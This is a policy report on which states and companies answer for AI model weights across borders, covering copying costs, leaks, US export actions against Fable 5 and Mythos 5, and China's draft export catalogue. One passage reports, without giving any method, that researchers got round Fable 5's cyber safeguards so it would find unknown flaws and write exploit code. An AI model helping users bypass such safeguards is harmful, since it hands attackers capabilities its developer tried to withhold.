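# Who answers for AI model weights across borders, and whether the rules lead to unauthorised copying

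## What model weights are and what it means to answer for them

A modern AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, a computer processes large amounts of text, images or other data and gradually adjusts the weights until the model's outputs come close to what the developer wants. Developers store the trained weights in one or more files, and anyone with those files and suitable hardware can run the model.

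Governments have begun to write rules for model weights, especially those of frontier models, the most capable of their time. Older trade rules developed around physical goods, which leave one country when they enter another. A file of weights can be copied to another country while the original stays in place. Copies may end up in a dozen countries, held by companies, universities or thieves the developer has never dealt with. Which state or company must answer for each copy remains unsettled, partly because "answering for" a copy can mean several different duties.

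### What the numbers do

When someone types a sentence into a language model, software first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Three words usually make about four tokens, according to the US research organisation RAND (2024). The software turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers, each of which multiplies and adds using the weights. The last layer produces a score for every token that could follow. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Different weights would produce different scores, and so a different answer.

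Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows how large a model can be. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (here, another word for weights) in 93 layers, according to *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's published description of the model. Most of the parameters belong to blocks called experts, and the model uses only a few experts for any one token, so about 104 billion parameters take part at a time. The holder, meaning whoever controls a copy, still needs the whole file because the next token may use different experts.

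*California SB 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. The definition doesn't mention where the parameter is stored, so a copy on a drive abroad contains model weights just as the original does.

### The weights and the service

Most users never receive a model's weights. They have remote access, which means they use the model over a network, either through a website or app or through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The service they reach includes the weights, the computers that run them, filters on inputs and outputs, user accounts and logs. A 2024 report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, describes how some developers guard their weights from the public and offer only remote access. These models have closed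 weights, while a model has open weights if its developer publishes the weights file for anyone to download.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets out a scale of access that runs from models nobody outside the developer can use, through apps and APIs, to an API that lets customers adjust the model, and then to full download. The last step matters most for control. Before it, the developer, or a host it has chosen, keeps the file and can close accounts, look for signs of misuse and repair a fault for every user at once. A person who has downloaded the weights can decline the repair and remove the model's built-in refusals by training it a little further.

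Weights also differ from the materials that produced them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) lists training data and code as separate components, which developers often withhold even when they release a model "openly". Nobody can rebuild the model from scratch without the data and code, but a holder of the weights has little need to, since it can already run and change the model.

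A model's outputs are also separate from its weights. A user abroad who asks a hosted model for the design of a radar part may receive information that export law restricts, even though the weights have not moved. Even a strict rule about weights does not solve this problem. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* raises it in response to a policy debate that has focused on chips and weights.

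### Why a copy works as well as the original

Model weights are stored as digital files, so a copy contains the same numbers in the same order. The same arithmetic on the same input gives the same scores, apart from small rounding differences between machines. The copy doesn't wear out, and the original holder still has its own files, so nothing goes missing that would reveal the copying.

RAND named only two things that someone with the weights still needs. One is computing power to run the model. The other is the architecture, the plan of how the layers fit together, which an expert might work out from the structure of the weights. The weights already hold the results of the expensive work. For training alone, RAND cited reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the *International AI Safety Report* now puts the cost for leading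 models at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Moving the result costs very little by comparison. Take a model with two trillion weights and store each one in a single byte, which is eight bits:

- 2 trillion weights × 1 byte = 2 terabytes
- 2 terabytes × 8 = 16 trillion bits
- 16 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 1,600 seconds

Two terabytes fit on one ordinary hard drive. A 10-gigabit-per-second link, a common speed between data centres, can transfer them in about 27 minutes if nothing slows it down. Developers often use two bytes per weight for greater precision, which doubles the size to 4 terabytes and the transfer time to about 53 minutes.

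They can also go the other way. Moonshot stores most of K3's weights at four bits, or half a byte, each. At that size, its 2.8 trillion weights would take up roughly 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is a little larger because some parts need more precision. The software developer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts it at 1.56 terabytes. Downloading that at 10 gigabits per second takes about 21 minutes, for a model with more weights than the one in the example.

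The size of the weights offers some protection. RAND expected it to make theft easier to monitor or prevent, and a developer that watches its network has a fair chance of noticing terabytes leaving. A thief who slows the transfer to 100 megabits per second, to blend in with other traffic, needs about 44 hours to copy the two-terabyte file. But size only helps protect weights inside a guarded data centre, not against a recipient that already has a lawful copy on its own machines.

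Running the model is harder than moving it. K3 is far too big for an ordinary PC and needs a powerful server with several specialised chips, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. Companies with such servers seem to get full value from a copy. Willison found seven providers already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, most at the same price as Moonshot.

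### How copies and abilities spread

Copies reach new holders by several routes, and the routes differ in what the developer knows about the person at the other end.

In a licensed deployment, the developer places a copy of the weights with a cloud company or a customer under contract. The developer knows who holds the copy and roughly where it is. The contract can forbid onward transfer, which means passing the copy to anyone else or moving it to another place, and can require the holder to delete the copy when the contract ends.

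Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer list everyone who holds them. NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral, which released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file among themselves with no central party in control. A site that hosts published weights can take down its own copy. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, this deters many casual wrongdoers, but a determined one can look for a copy elsewhere. *Moonshot AI releases world's largest open-weight model by parameter count* (Mo and Wu, 2026) cites a Chinese ministry's figure of more than 10 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese open-weight models. One user may download the same model many times, so there must be fewer holders than downloads, though nobody seems to know how many fewer.

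Developers can attach conditions to the weights they publish. K3's licence lets most people use the weights freely, but a business that sells access to models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its group takes in more than $20 million over any twelve months. It is doubtful whether such terms hold across borders. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes despite licence terms that prohibited this.

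A leak starts from a lawful copy, when someone the developer trusted with the weights passes them on or posts them online. The contract gives the developer a claim only against that recipient, not against the thousands who download the file afterwards. RAND counted one known case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked permanently.

Weights can also be stolen, either by outsiders who break into the developer's systems or by staff who carry the file out. The *International AI Safety Report* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Staff with access are still a concern. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* (The Indian Express) reports that US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, though the allegation concerns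 conversations, not weights. Know-how shared in conversation is harder to guard than a file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which a company can keep on a few secured servers, with techniques, which are found in documents, chat messages and people's heads.

Distillation transfers a model's abilities without copying its weights file. A developer puts many questions to someone else's model and trains its own model on the answers. Digital Trends reports that White House officials have accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable model. The resulting weights are new and have their own developer and place of training, so a law that covers only copies of the original file does not cover them.

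"Unauthorised copying" here means any copy or onward transfer made without the permission that the law or the developer requires. It includes leaks, thefts, and transfers that break a licence. Distillation does not count, even where it breaches a service's terms of use, because it does not transfer any weights.

The same weights can also pass through several of these routes. A licensed copy can leak, strangers can republish it, and someone can then make a derivative model by training it further, merging it with another model or compressing it. The final holder may not know where the weights came from.

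### What ties a model to a state

To apply its law to a model, a state needs some fact that links it to the model, which lawyers call a connecting factor. For a machine or a shipment of chemicals, the usual connecting factors tend to point to the same state, at least at first, but for weights they can easily point to different states.

Suppose a firm based in country A trains a model called Heron in a data centre there. A parent company in B owns the firm. The copy that answers customers' requests runs on rented servers in C, and the firm sells the service in D. An engineer working for a customer in D is a citizen of E.

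| Connecting factor | What the law looks at | State for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Place of training | Where the computers that produced the weights stood | A |
| Developer's seat | Where the firm that trained the model has its legal home | A |
| Owner's seat | Where the company that controls the firm has its legal home | B |
| Place of the copy | Where a given file sits now | C |
| Place of sale | Where customers buy or use the model | D |
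| User's nationality | Which citizenship the person with access holds | E |

A appears twice only because the firm trained Heron at home. If it had rented computers in another country, the top two rows would differ too. A is also Heron's origin state, the state whose law governs the developer that trained the model.

If all five states apply their own factor, the firm faces five sets of rules for one product. Heron could also fall under no law, even though four of the states have laws about AI models. This would happen if A regulated only models on sale in A, B only models trained in B, C only firms with their seat in C, and D only copies kept in D, while E had no rule.

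Moving a copy also affects the factors differently. If someone steals Heron and takes it to country F, the place of training is still A, but A's courts may have no power over the thief. The copy is now in F, whose authorities could act but may not know the file is there. If a company in F then merges Heron with a model from somewhere else, even the place of training becomes debatable. A related difficulty arises in California's law, which measures a model's size by adding the computation a developer spends on later modifications to that of the original training run. This rule determines the size of the derivative but not its origin.

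Export law has long taken nationality into account. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as a deemed export, as if the technology had crossed the border. Just Security gives an example in which a transfer to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, while the same transfer to a South African in the United States may trigger the deemed-export rules. A remote service can't easily apply these rules, because users can misstate who they are and where they are.

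### Four meanings of responsibility

A connecting factor identifies the state, but not what that state requires or of whom. People who argue that a country or a company should "be responsible" for a model may mean any of four duties.

Under a licensing rule, anyone who wants to send a copy of a model's weights must get permission first. In January 2025 the United States wrote such a rule for the weights of the most advanced models, covering exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The Commerce Department announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, but a year later it had not been formally repealed, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office. Licensing depends on the sender asking for permission, which a firm shipping a copy to a customer can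 do but a thief won't.

**The duty to secure the weights** lasts as long as the weights are secret. California places a version of it on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and whose group earned over $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by outsiders or their own people. The law sets no level of security. It binds the company that trained the model, so a cloud firm that holds a licensed copy has no such duty under it.

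**Paying for harm.** The question of who pays arises only after harm has occurred, and a victim normally has to connect that harm to someone's conduct. If a fraudster in D uses an altered copy of Heron, the victim might seek compensation from the fraudster, who may be impossible to find, or from the firm in A, its parent in B, the person who altered the model or the company that hosted the altered version. The *International AI Safety Report* says it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. Of the four duties, this looks the least settled for weights.

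**Having to report or recover a lost copy.** California requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But unauthorised access to weights, or their removal, counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's best model and nobody was hurt, the developer could owe the state no report under that category. Recovery is harder than reporting, because investigators who find and delete a stolen file still don't know whether other copies exist.

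A company can meet one of these duties and fail another. The firm in A may lawfully send Heron to C under an export licence and then lose it there through careless security. The duties can also fall on different parties in different states. For example, A might license the export, C might require the data centre to guard the copy, and D might make the seller pay when a customer suffers harm.

Four views compete over how to assign these duties:

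- The developer's home state should answer for the weights, wherever copies of them go.
- The state where a company sells the model, or where a copy sits, should answer for it by placing duties on the seller or the holder.
- Weights that a developer has published should circulate freely, and the law should deal with harmful uses instead of with copies.
- States should share the responsibility under an international agreement that settles which of them does what.

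## Making the developer's home country responsible

The main argument for making the origin state responsible is that it has the most power before a release, when one company holds the file and the state where that company has its seat can inspect it, fine it or prosecute its managers. The state loses some of this power with every copy that leaves the company. Suppose the firm in country A discovers, six months after training, that Heron can write working attacks on water systems. If the weights have never left the firm's own servers, A can order the firm to switch the model off that afternoon. If the firm has licensed copies to 20 data centres abroad, A needs 20 operators to cooperate, and its courts may have no power over most of them. If the firm has published the weights, an order from A has no effect on the copies people have already downloaded.

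Too much caution is also easier to correct than too little, because a state can later grant a licence it wrongly refused but can't undo a release. In an invented example, there is a 2% chance that Heron has a dangerous ability which a three-month review would find, and releasing it anyway would cause $50 billion of harm. On average the review prevents 2% of $50 billion, or $1 billion, so it is worth doing if the delay costs less than that. Nobody has reliable figures for a real model. The review is also less useful if a developer in another country has already published a model with the same ability, because an attacker wouldn't need Heron.

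The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, made a version of this case in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025). The framework draws on intelligence assessments that advanced models could help people without expert training build weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. BIS also expected large benefits, for example in access to health care and education, if vetted organisations held the models securely. A licence requirement lets officials screen recipients before they receive the weights.

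All this assumes that the home country will use its power well. Its government answers to its own voters, who gain from the model's sales and suffer only part of any harm abroad. The government may also hold a model back for commercial or diplomatic advantage and call this a safety measure. The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, have both tried to control models at the source, and their attempts give some idea of how this works in practice.

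### The AI Diffusion Rule

The *Framework*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, dealt mainly with the export of advanced chips, but it also created a licence requirement for weights. US export law lists sensitive items under Export Control Classification Numbers, and the number determines which exports need a licence. BIS gave model weights a new number, 4E091. An exporter would have worked through the rule roughly as follows:

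1. Check whether the developer had published the weights. The rule covered only closed weights, so published ones needed no licence.
2. Check the amount of training. The control applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.
3. Look at the recipient. The licence requirement was worldwide, but an exception let companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 partner countries, such as Britain and Japan, receive weights without a licence if they met its conditions.
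4. Apply for a licence for anyone else. For China and other countries under a US arms embargo, BIS would start from a presumption of refusal, and an allied company couldn't use the exception to place a copy there.

10^26 is a FLOP threshold, a legal cut-off based on the number of arithmetic operations in training. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token of training text, so a model that used one trillion weights for every token would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. A developer can calculate this before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But the threshold becomes outdated as better methods let developers get the same ability from fewer operations.

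Because the rule left out open weights, a company that needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil needed none to publish them for the whole world. The exclusion fitted existing practice, since US export law generally doesn't cover software and technology that anyone can already get, and there are arguments for open release. But the exclusion weakens the argument from irreversibility, because publication is the one kind of release that no state can reverse.

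The rule could also cover weights that a foreign developer trained abroad, if the training used advanced chips subject to US export law. If Heron's developer used such chips in A, the United States could have required a licence before the firm sent the file to a customer in a third country. A would still be Heron's origin state, but the United States would also have a claim, based on the hardware. That claim is easy to defend as a way to stop developers from avoiding the rule by training abroad. For A, however, it would mean that another government decides where A's own company can send its work.

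Exporters never had to follow any of this. BIS had given them until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the Commerce Department, by then under the Trump administration, gave up enforcement two days before the deadline. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO later found that the instruction not to enforce was a rule under the law that lets Congress review new regulations. Commerce had not sent it to Congress. 4E091 stayed in the regulations with no effect until 19 November 2026, when BIS formally removed it along with most of the Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports.

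The rule remained in the regulations for 22 months but produced no record of licences granted or refused, so there is no way to tell whether it would have kept weights from the people it was meant to exclude. Its history does show that origin control can leave foreign customers subject to policy changes they cannot influence. A foreign customer planning a data centre around a US model would have faced a worldwide licence requirement in January and a promise not to enforce it in May.

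### The letters about Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law against a single developer. On 9 June the US company Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public model with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had helped test the model and approved its release. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises public reporting that another US company then warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. The method let users get the model to find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them.

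On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about two related models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed an individual licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person". In US export law, that term covers companies incorporated abroad and anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so it included foreign staff at Anthropic's US offices. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

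Commerce sent what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. With such a letter, BIS can tell one company in private that it needs a licence for something, without first writing a rule for the whole industry. Lutnick relied on two legal grounds:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used this power before.
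- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules under that Act, lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Anthropic disabled both models for everyone late the same day, including American customers, whom the order did not mention. Kahn (2026) reported that the order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, and that the company said it had no technical way to block only foreign users at such short notice.

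The shutdown supports the claim that an origin state can act quickly. One letter stopped a service worldwide within hours, which no other government could have done. But it worked because Anthropic still had the weights and either ran the service itself or used hosts that would follow its instructions. If the company had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the same letter three days later could not have stopped others from running the model.

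Using nationality as the test is harder to defend. A flaw in the safeguards is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, and if Anthropic had been able to separate its users by nationality, the American would have kept access. The test makes more sense if the main worry was foreign intelligence services, the subject of section 744.22. Even then, the order covered far more people than the nationals of the countries listed in that section. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis, but calls a licence requirement for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose, unprecedented.

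This was a particular problem for allies. The Diffusion Rule had given companies from 18 partner countries a way to receive weights without a licence. The June letter had no such exemption, so a hospital in Canada needed the same permission to use Fable 5 as a government agency in Russia. An ally that had built public services on the model would have had no vote on the decision, no notice of it and no obvious place to appeal. Supporters of origin control can answer that an emergency order has to be broad at first and that officials can narrow it later. The export lawyer Loveless sets out that reasoning in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*: if a bypass might give foreigners dangerous cyber abilities, the cautious course is to stop access at once and debate the technical merits later.

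Commerce later narrowed the order, starting with American organisations. In a letter on 26 June, two weeks after the first, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described them as US operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and wrote that the company had promised to work with the government on standards for releases. Fable 5, the public model, stayed under the full requirement.

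On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that 18 days passed between the first letter and the last, and that Anthropic restored access on 1 July. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick said he withdrew the controls because BIS had evaluated the diversion risk the models "now" presented. The word "now" implies that something had changed since 12 June, presumably the safeguards, but he doesn't specify what in the quoted text.

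Some members of Congress had objected to the process in a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). They wrote that an action against one company appeared to be a significant new use of export powers and raised questions for the whole US industry. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). He may be right about the law, but this means that a few officials in one department could withdraw a widely used model worldwide without the agreement of anyone outside it.

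### Whether using a model counts as an export

Anthropic's foreign customers had only remote access to its models, so the June order depended on treating the use of a hosted model as an export. Lawyers still disagree about whether it is one.

A deemed export is treated as going to the country of the foreigner's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that a company needs a licence to release controlled technology or source code to that person if it would need one to send the same thing to that country. The doctrine normally affects people from some countries much more than others, but the June letter required a licence for every destination, so releases to foreigners of any nationality required one.

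Whether giving a foreigner access to a model counts as a release of technology probably depends on what the foreigner can see. An Anthropic engineer who works directly with the weights can copy or study them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* accepts that this kind of access is probably a release, and cites the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's view that the weights are the technology. A customer who types a question does not see the weights, architecture or source code, and the essay concludes that calling this exchange a release is "a considerable stretch".

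BIS's past statements favour the narrower reading. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS also treated cloud computing and online software as services outside export control, so long as the provider does not transfer the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied heavily on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website when it sent the letter. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items, which suggests that BIS does not already have that power.

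The government could reply that foreign customers can copy a model's abilities through a service by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of distilling its models. If foreign customers can do this, giving them access might amount to releasing the model gradually.

The essay in Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read. A computer translates it into object code, which the computer can run but people can hardly read. The regulations expressly exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes, with great effort, reconstruct something like the source code from it. By the same reasoning, a chat with Fable 5 shouldn't count as a release just because someone might use such chats to distill the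 model.

The distillation argument is also weak because even a successful distiller does not obtain the original weights, and almost no user attempts distillation. A rule aimed at distillation would target accounts that send enormous numbers of questions, regardless of the user's nationality.

Rozenshtein has suggested a different theory, based on the model's answers. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use certain items, so some answers might be technology, and the provider has plainly released them to the user. This theory fits what seems to have worried officials in June, since the danger came from the exploit code the model could write. But it would justify requiring a licence for particular answers, while Lutnick's letter required one for the models themselves. The letter also didn't identify any controlled item that the models would help to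 make. Mayer Brown sees the same gap and adds that Commerce had never before treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

Commerce had few better tools. The entry for weights, 4E091, was still formally in the regulations in June, although the department had promised not to enforce it. Reviving it would have covered copies of the file but not the service. Treasury's sanctions powers reach further in one respect, since US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. But the sanctions statute protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and Treasury has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter. A presidential order on foreign threats to US information technology was another option, but it was written with imports in mind and applies only to particular foreign adversaries.

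Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court to cancel the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which removed most of what the company wanted the court to stop. The legal question still seems open, and BIS still holds the broader view of its powers. In November 2026 it used export law to restrict remote access to advanced chips, again without waiting for Congress to pass the bill, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.

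4E091 has been repealed and the June controls withdrawn, so no US export control written specifically for model weights appears to be in force in December 2026. General controls still apply to any item under the export regulations, so a developer that knowingly sent controlled technology to a Chinese military intelligence agency would need a licence. Commerce can also send another letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS instead identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control in a temporary category for items not yet on the main list, so that developers would know before a release whether they needed permission.

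### China's draft export catalogue

China has chosen to publish its criteria first. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Companies can't export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, lists six of the AI entries as prohibited and 17 as restricted.

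For large models, the draft has three tests, and a model that meets any one of them would need a licence:

- The developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It has reached a "global leading" level, which the draft defines as a place in the world's top ten.

The licence would cover more than 4E091 did. Besides the weights, it would cover important checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), source code, architecture designs, and techniques for training a model or running it faster. A company that sent a foreign partner its training methods but no weights could still need a licence.

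The 10^26 test matches the American figure, but at present it catches nothing in China. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the most heavily trained Chinese models used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips than American ones, and many save computation with designs like Kimi K3's, which uses only a small part of its weights for each token. The rule of thumb shows how much difference this makes:

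- 6 × 104 billion weights × 160 trillion tokens ≈ 10^26 operations
- 6 × 2.8 trillion weights × 6 trillion tokens ≈ 10^26 operations

K3 would need about 160 trillion tokens of training to cross the threshold, while a model of the same total size that used all its weights for every token would need only about 6 trillion. A threshold based on operations therefore understates the size of models like K3, which use only some of their weights for each token.

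The parameter test corrects for this. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models since mid-2024 that exceed two trillion parameters: K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. Several other developers have models above or near one trillion and could exceed two trillion with their next release. But developers choose how many parameters to use, so they could stay outside the rule by building a nearly as capable model with 1.9 trillion.

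The top-ten test would be harder to avoid and harder to apply. It covers overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety and training efficiency, and the draft doesn't name an organisation whose ranking counts. A modest model could qualify because many people use it. A model's status could also change when a competitor releases something better, even if its own weights stay the same. The test can't go out of date the way a fixed number does, since there will always be ten leading models. But it offers little certainty to a company trying to sign a two-year contract with a foreign customer.

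Other entries depend on a model's training data or its purpose. The draft would prohibit the export of models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive legal category of data, and restrict the export of those trained on "important data", whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. This would apply even if the data stayed in China and only the weights left. Models would be exempt if important data made up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer met other conditions, such as preventing the model from reproducing the data. If the ministries measure by tokens, a model trained on 20 trillion tokens could include up to 20 billion tokens of important data. The draft would also prohibit the export of technologies for AI-assisted cyberattacks and for generating malicious code, and of AI agents designed for defence, core government systems or critical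 infrastructure. Tools that find software vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders use, would need a licence if they met the draft's technical criteria.

Accounts differ on how these entries fit together. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes the size and ranking tests as applying to models trained on important data. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal treats those tests as a separate entry from the one on important data, so a large model would need a licence whatever its training data. The firm's reading follows the draft entry by entry and is probably safer for a company to plan around.

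The ministries distinguish between ways of taking a model abroad. They mainly ask whether restricted technology moves out of China.

| Way of reaching users abroad | What leaves China | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| App, website or API running on servers in China | The model's answers | Outside the licence requirement |
| Weights delivered to a foreign customer | A full copy, under the customer's control | Licence needed |
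| Model running on the Chinese provider's own servers abroad | A full copy, under the provider's control | An export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| Lightweight version on a phone or PC | A reduced model | Outside the licence requirement |
| New open release | A full copy, for anyone | Streamlined procedures, such as an automatic licence |
| Technology already in the public domain | Nothing that is still private | Outside the licence requirement |

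China's draft treats services in the opposite way to the American position in June. On Commerce's theory, a user in Singapore who put a question to Fable 5 in the middle of that month would have received an export. If the same person puts a question to a large Chinese model on a server in Beijing, the draft treats it as a service, because the customer can use the model without receiving the technology. China's approach is easier to apply, since a provider knows the location of its weights much better than the nationalities of its users. But it doesn't address the danger that prompted the June letter. A foreign user who got around the safeguards of a model in Beijing could have it write exploit code without any weights crossing a border. The provider would still have to check its other legal duties, including those on personal data.

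Placing the weights on a foreign server counts as an export even if the Chinese company owns the server and keeps the only password. The ministries consider this less risky than a sale, because the company can still control who uses the copy and can delete it, so they propose the automatic licence. Some risk remains, because a court in the host country could order the company to hand over the file, or the police there could seize the server. An automatic licence at least lets Beijing know that a copy is there.

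Lightweight versions are treated more leniently than any other copies that leave the country, probably because compressing a model to fit on a phone removes much of its ability. But the ministries have not fully defined the category, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to assume that the label "on-device" will be enough to qualify.

The draft's treatment of open release fits least well with the case for origin control. Nobody can recall weights once they are published, yet the draft makes publishing them easier than selling them to one known customer. The ministries exclude technology that is already public, which makes sense because a licence could no longer keep it in China. K3's published weights could therefore still circulate freely, although the model is well above the parameter limit. New releases seem to get easier treatment mainly for economic reasons. Open weights have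 won Chinese developers users and trust abroad, as ChinaTalk argues, and a strict licence would put that at risk. It is unclear how automatic the licence would be in practice. If officials can refuse it, they have a last chance to stop a dangerous release; otherwise, it is closer to a notification.

The ministries have given safety as a reason for the whole proposal. A spokesperson said the controls would help prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. The catalogue has also served other purposes. ChinaTalk describes its recent additions, such as rare-earth processing, as technologies that China dominates and can use as leverage over other countries, and reads several of the new AI entries as protection for intellectual property. A state can want both safety and leverage, but they lead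 to different decisions. A government concerned only with safety would refuse a dangerous model to everyone, while one that wants leverage has a reason to license the same model to friendly buyers.

One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, including exports already under way. The rule applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad (for example, by supplying weights), or passes control of it to a foreign owner, a situation that arose when Meta tried to buy the start-up Manus. The ministry can add other cases by notice. Registration isn't a licence. A company that registers an export doesn't have to wait for the new catalogue to permit it, but must still obey the existing catalogue.

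ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with an interim register. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be a way to learn about open releases and code that companies share within their own group. This information is useful to an origin state, which can't answer for copies it doesn't know about. But it is limited to what exporters report, and someone who steals a file won't report it.

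Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, according to The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry*. The ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December, so the three tests and the licence requirement are still proposals. The existing duty to register remains in force.

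## Making the seller or the holder of a copy responsible

A developer's home state loses power over a model as copies leave its territory, and the people a copy harms often live elsewhere. Two related views therefore base responsibility on something other than the developer's location. On the market view, whoever offers a model to customers in a territory answers to the authorities there, wherever the weights are stored. On the control view, whoever can run, change or delete a copy is responsible for it.

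The practical advantage of the market view is that a state can enforce its rules without help from the developer's home government. It can shut a foreign company out of its market even though it can't send inspectors into a foreign data centre, so a company that wants the customers has a reason to comply. The state can also hold domestic and foreign companies to the same rules. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wants the United States to make compliance with its safety protocols a condition of market access for every model, foreign or domestic. He thinks this would also give the country more leverage in talks with China, but he concedes that US law can't easily reach companies, customers and data centres abroad.

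The leverage depends on the size of the market. If customers in a small country bring a developer $5 million a year in profit and the country's rules cost $10 million a year to follow, the developer will leave. The European Union has 27 member states and one set of rules for models, so it is a better test of the idea.

### The EU AI Act and foreign developers

The EU's AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the Union market, wherever they are based, and calls the responsible party the provider. The current text, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. Giving the model away in the course of a commercial activity also counts.

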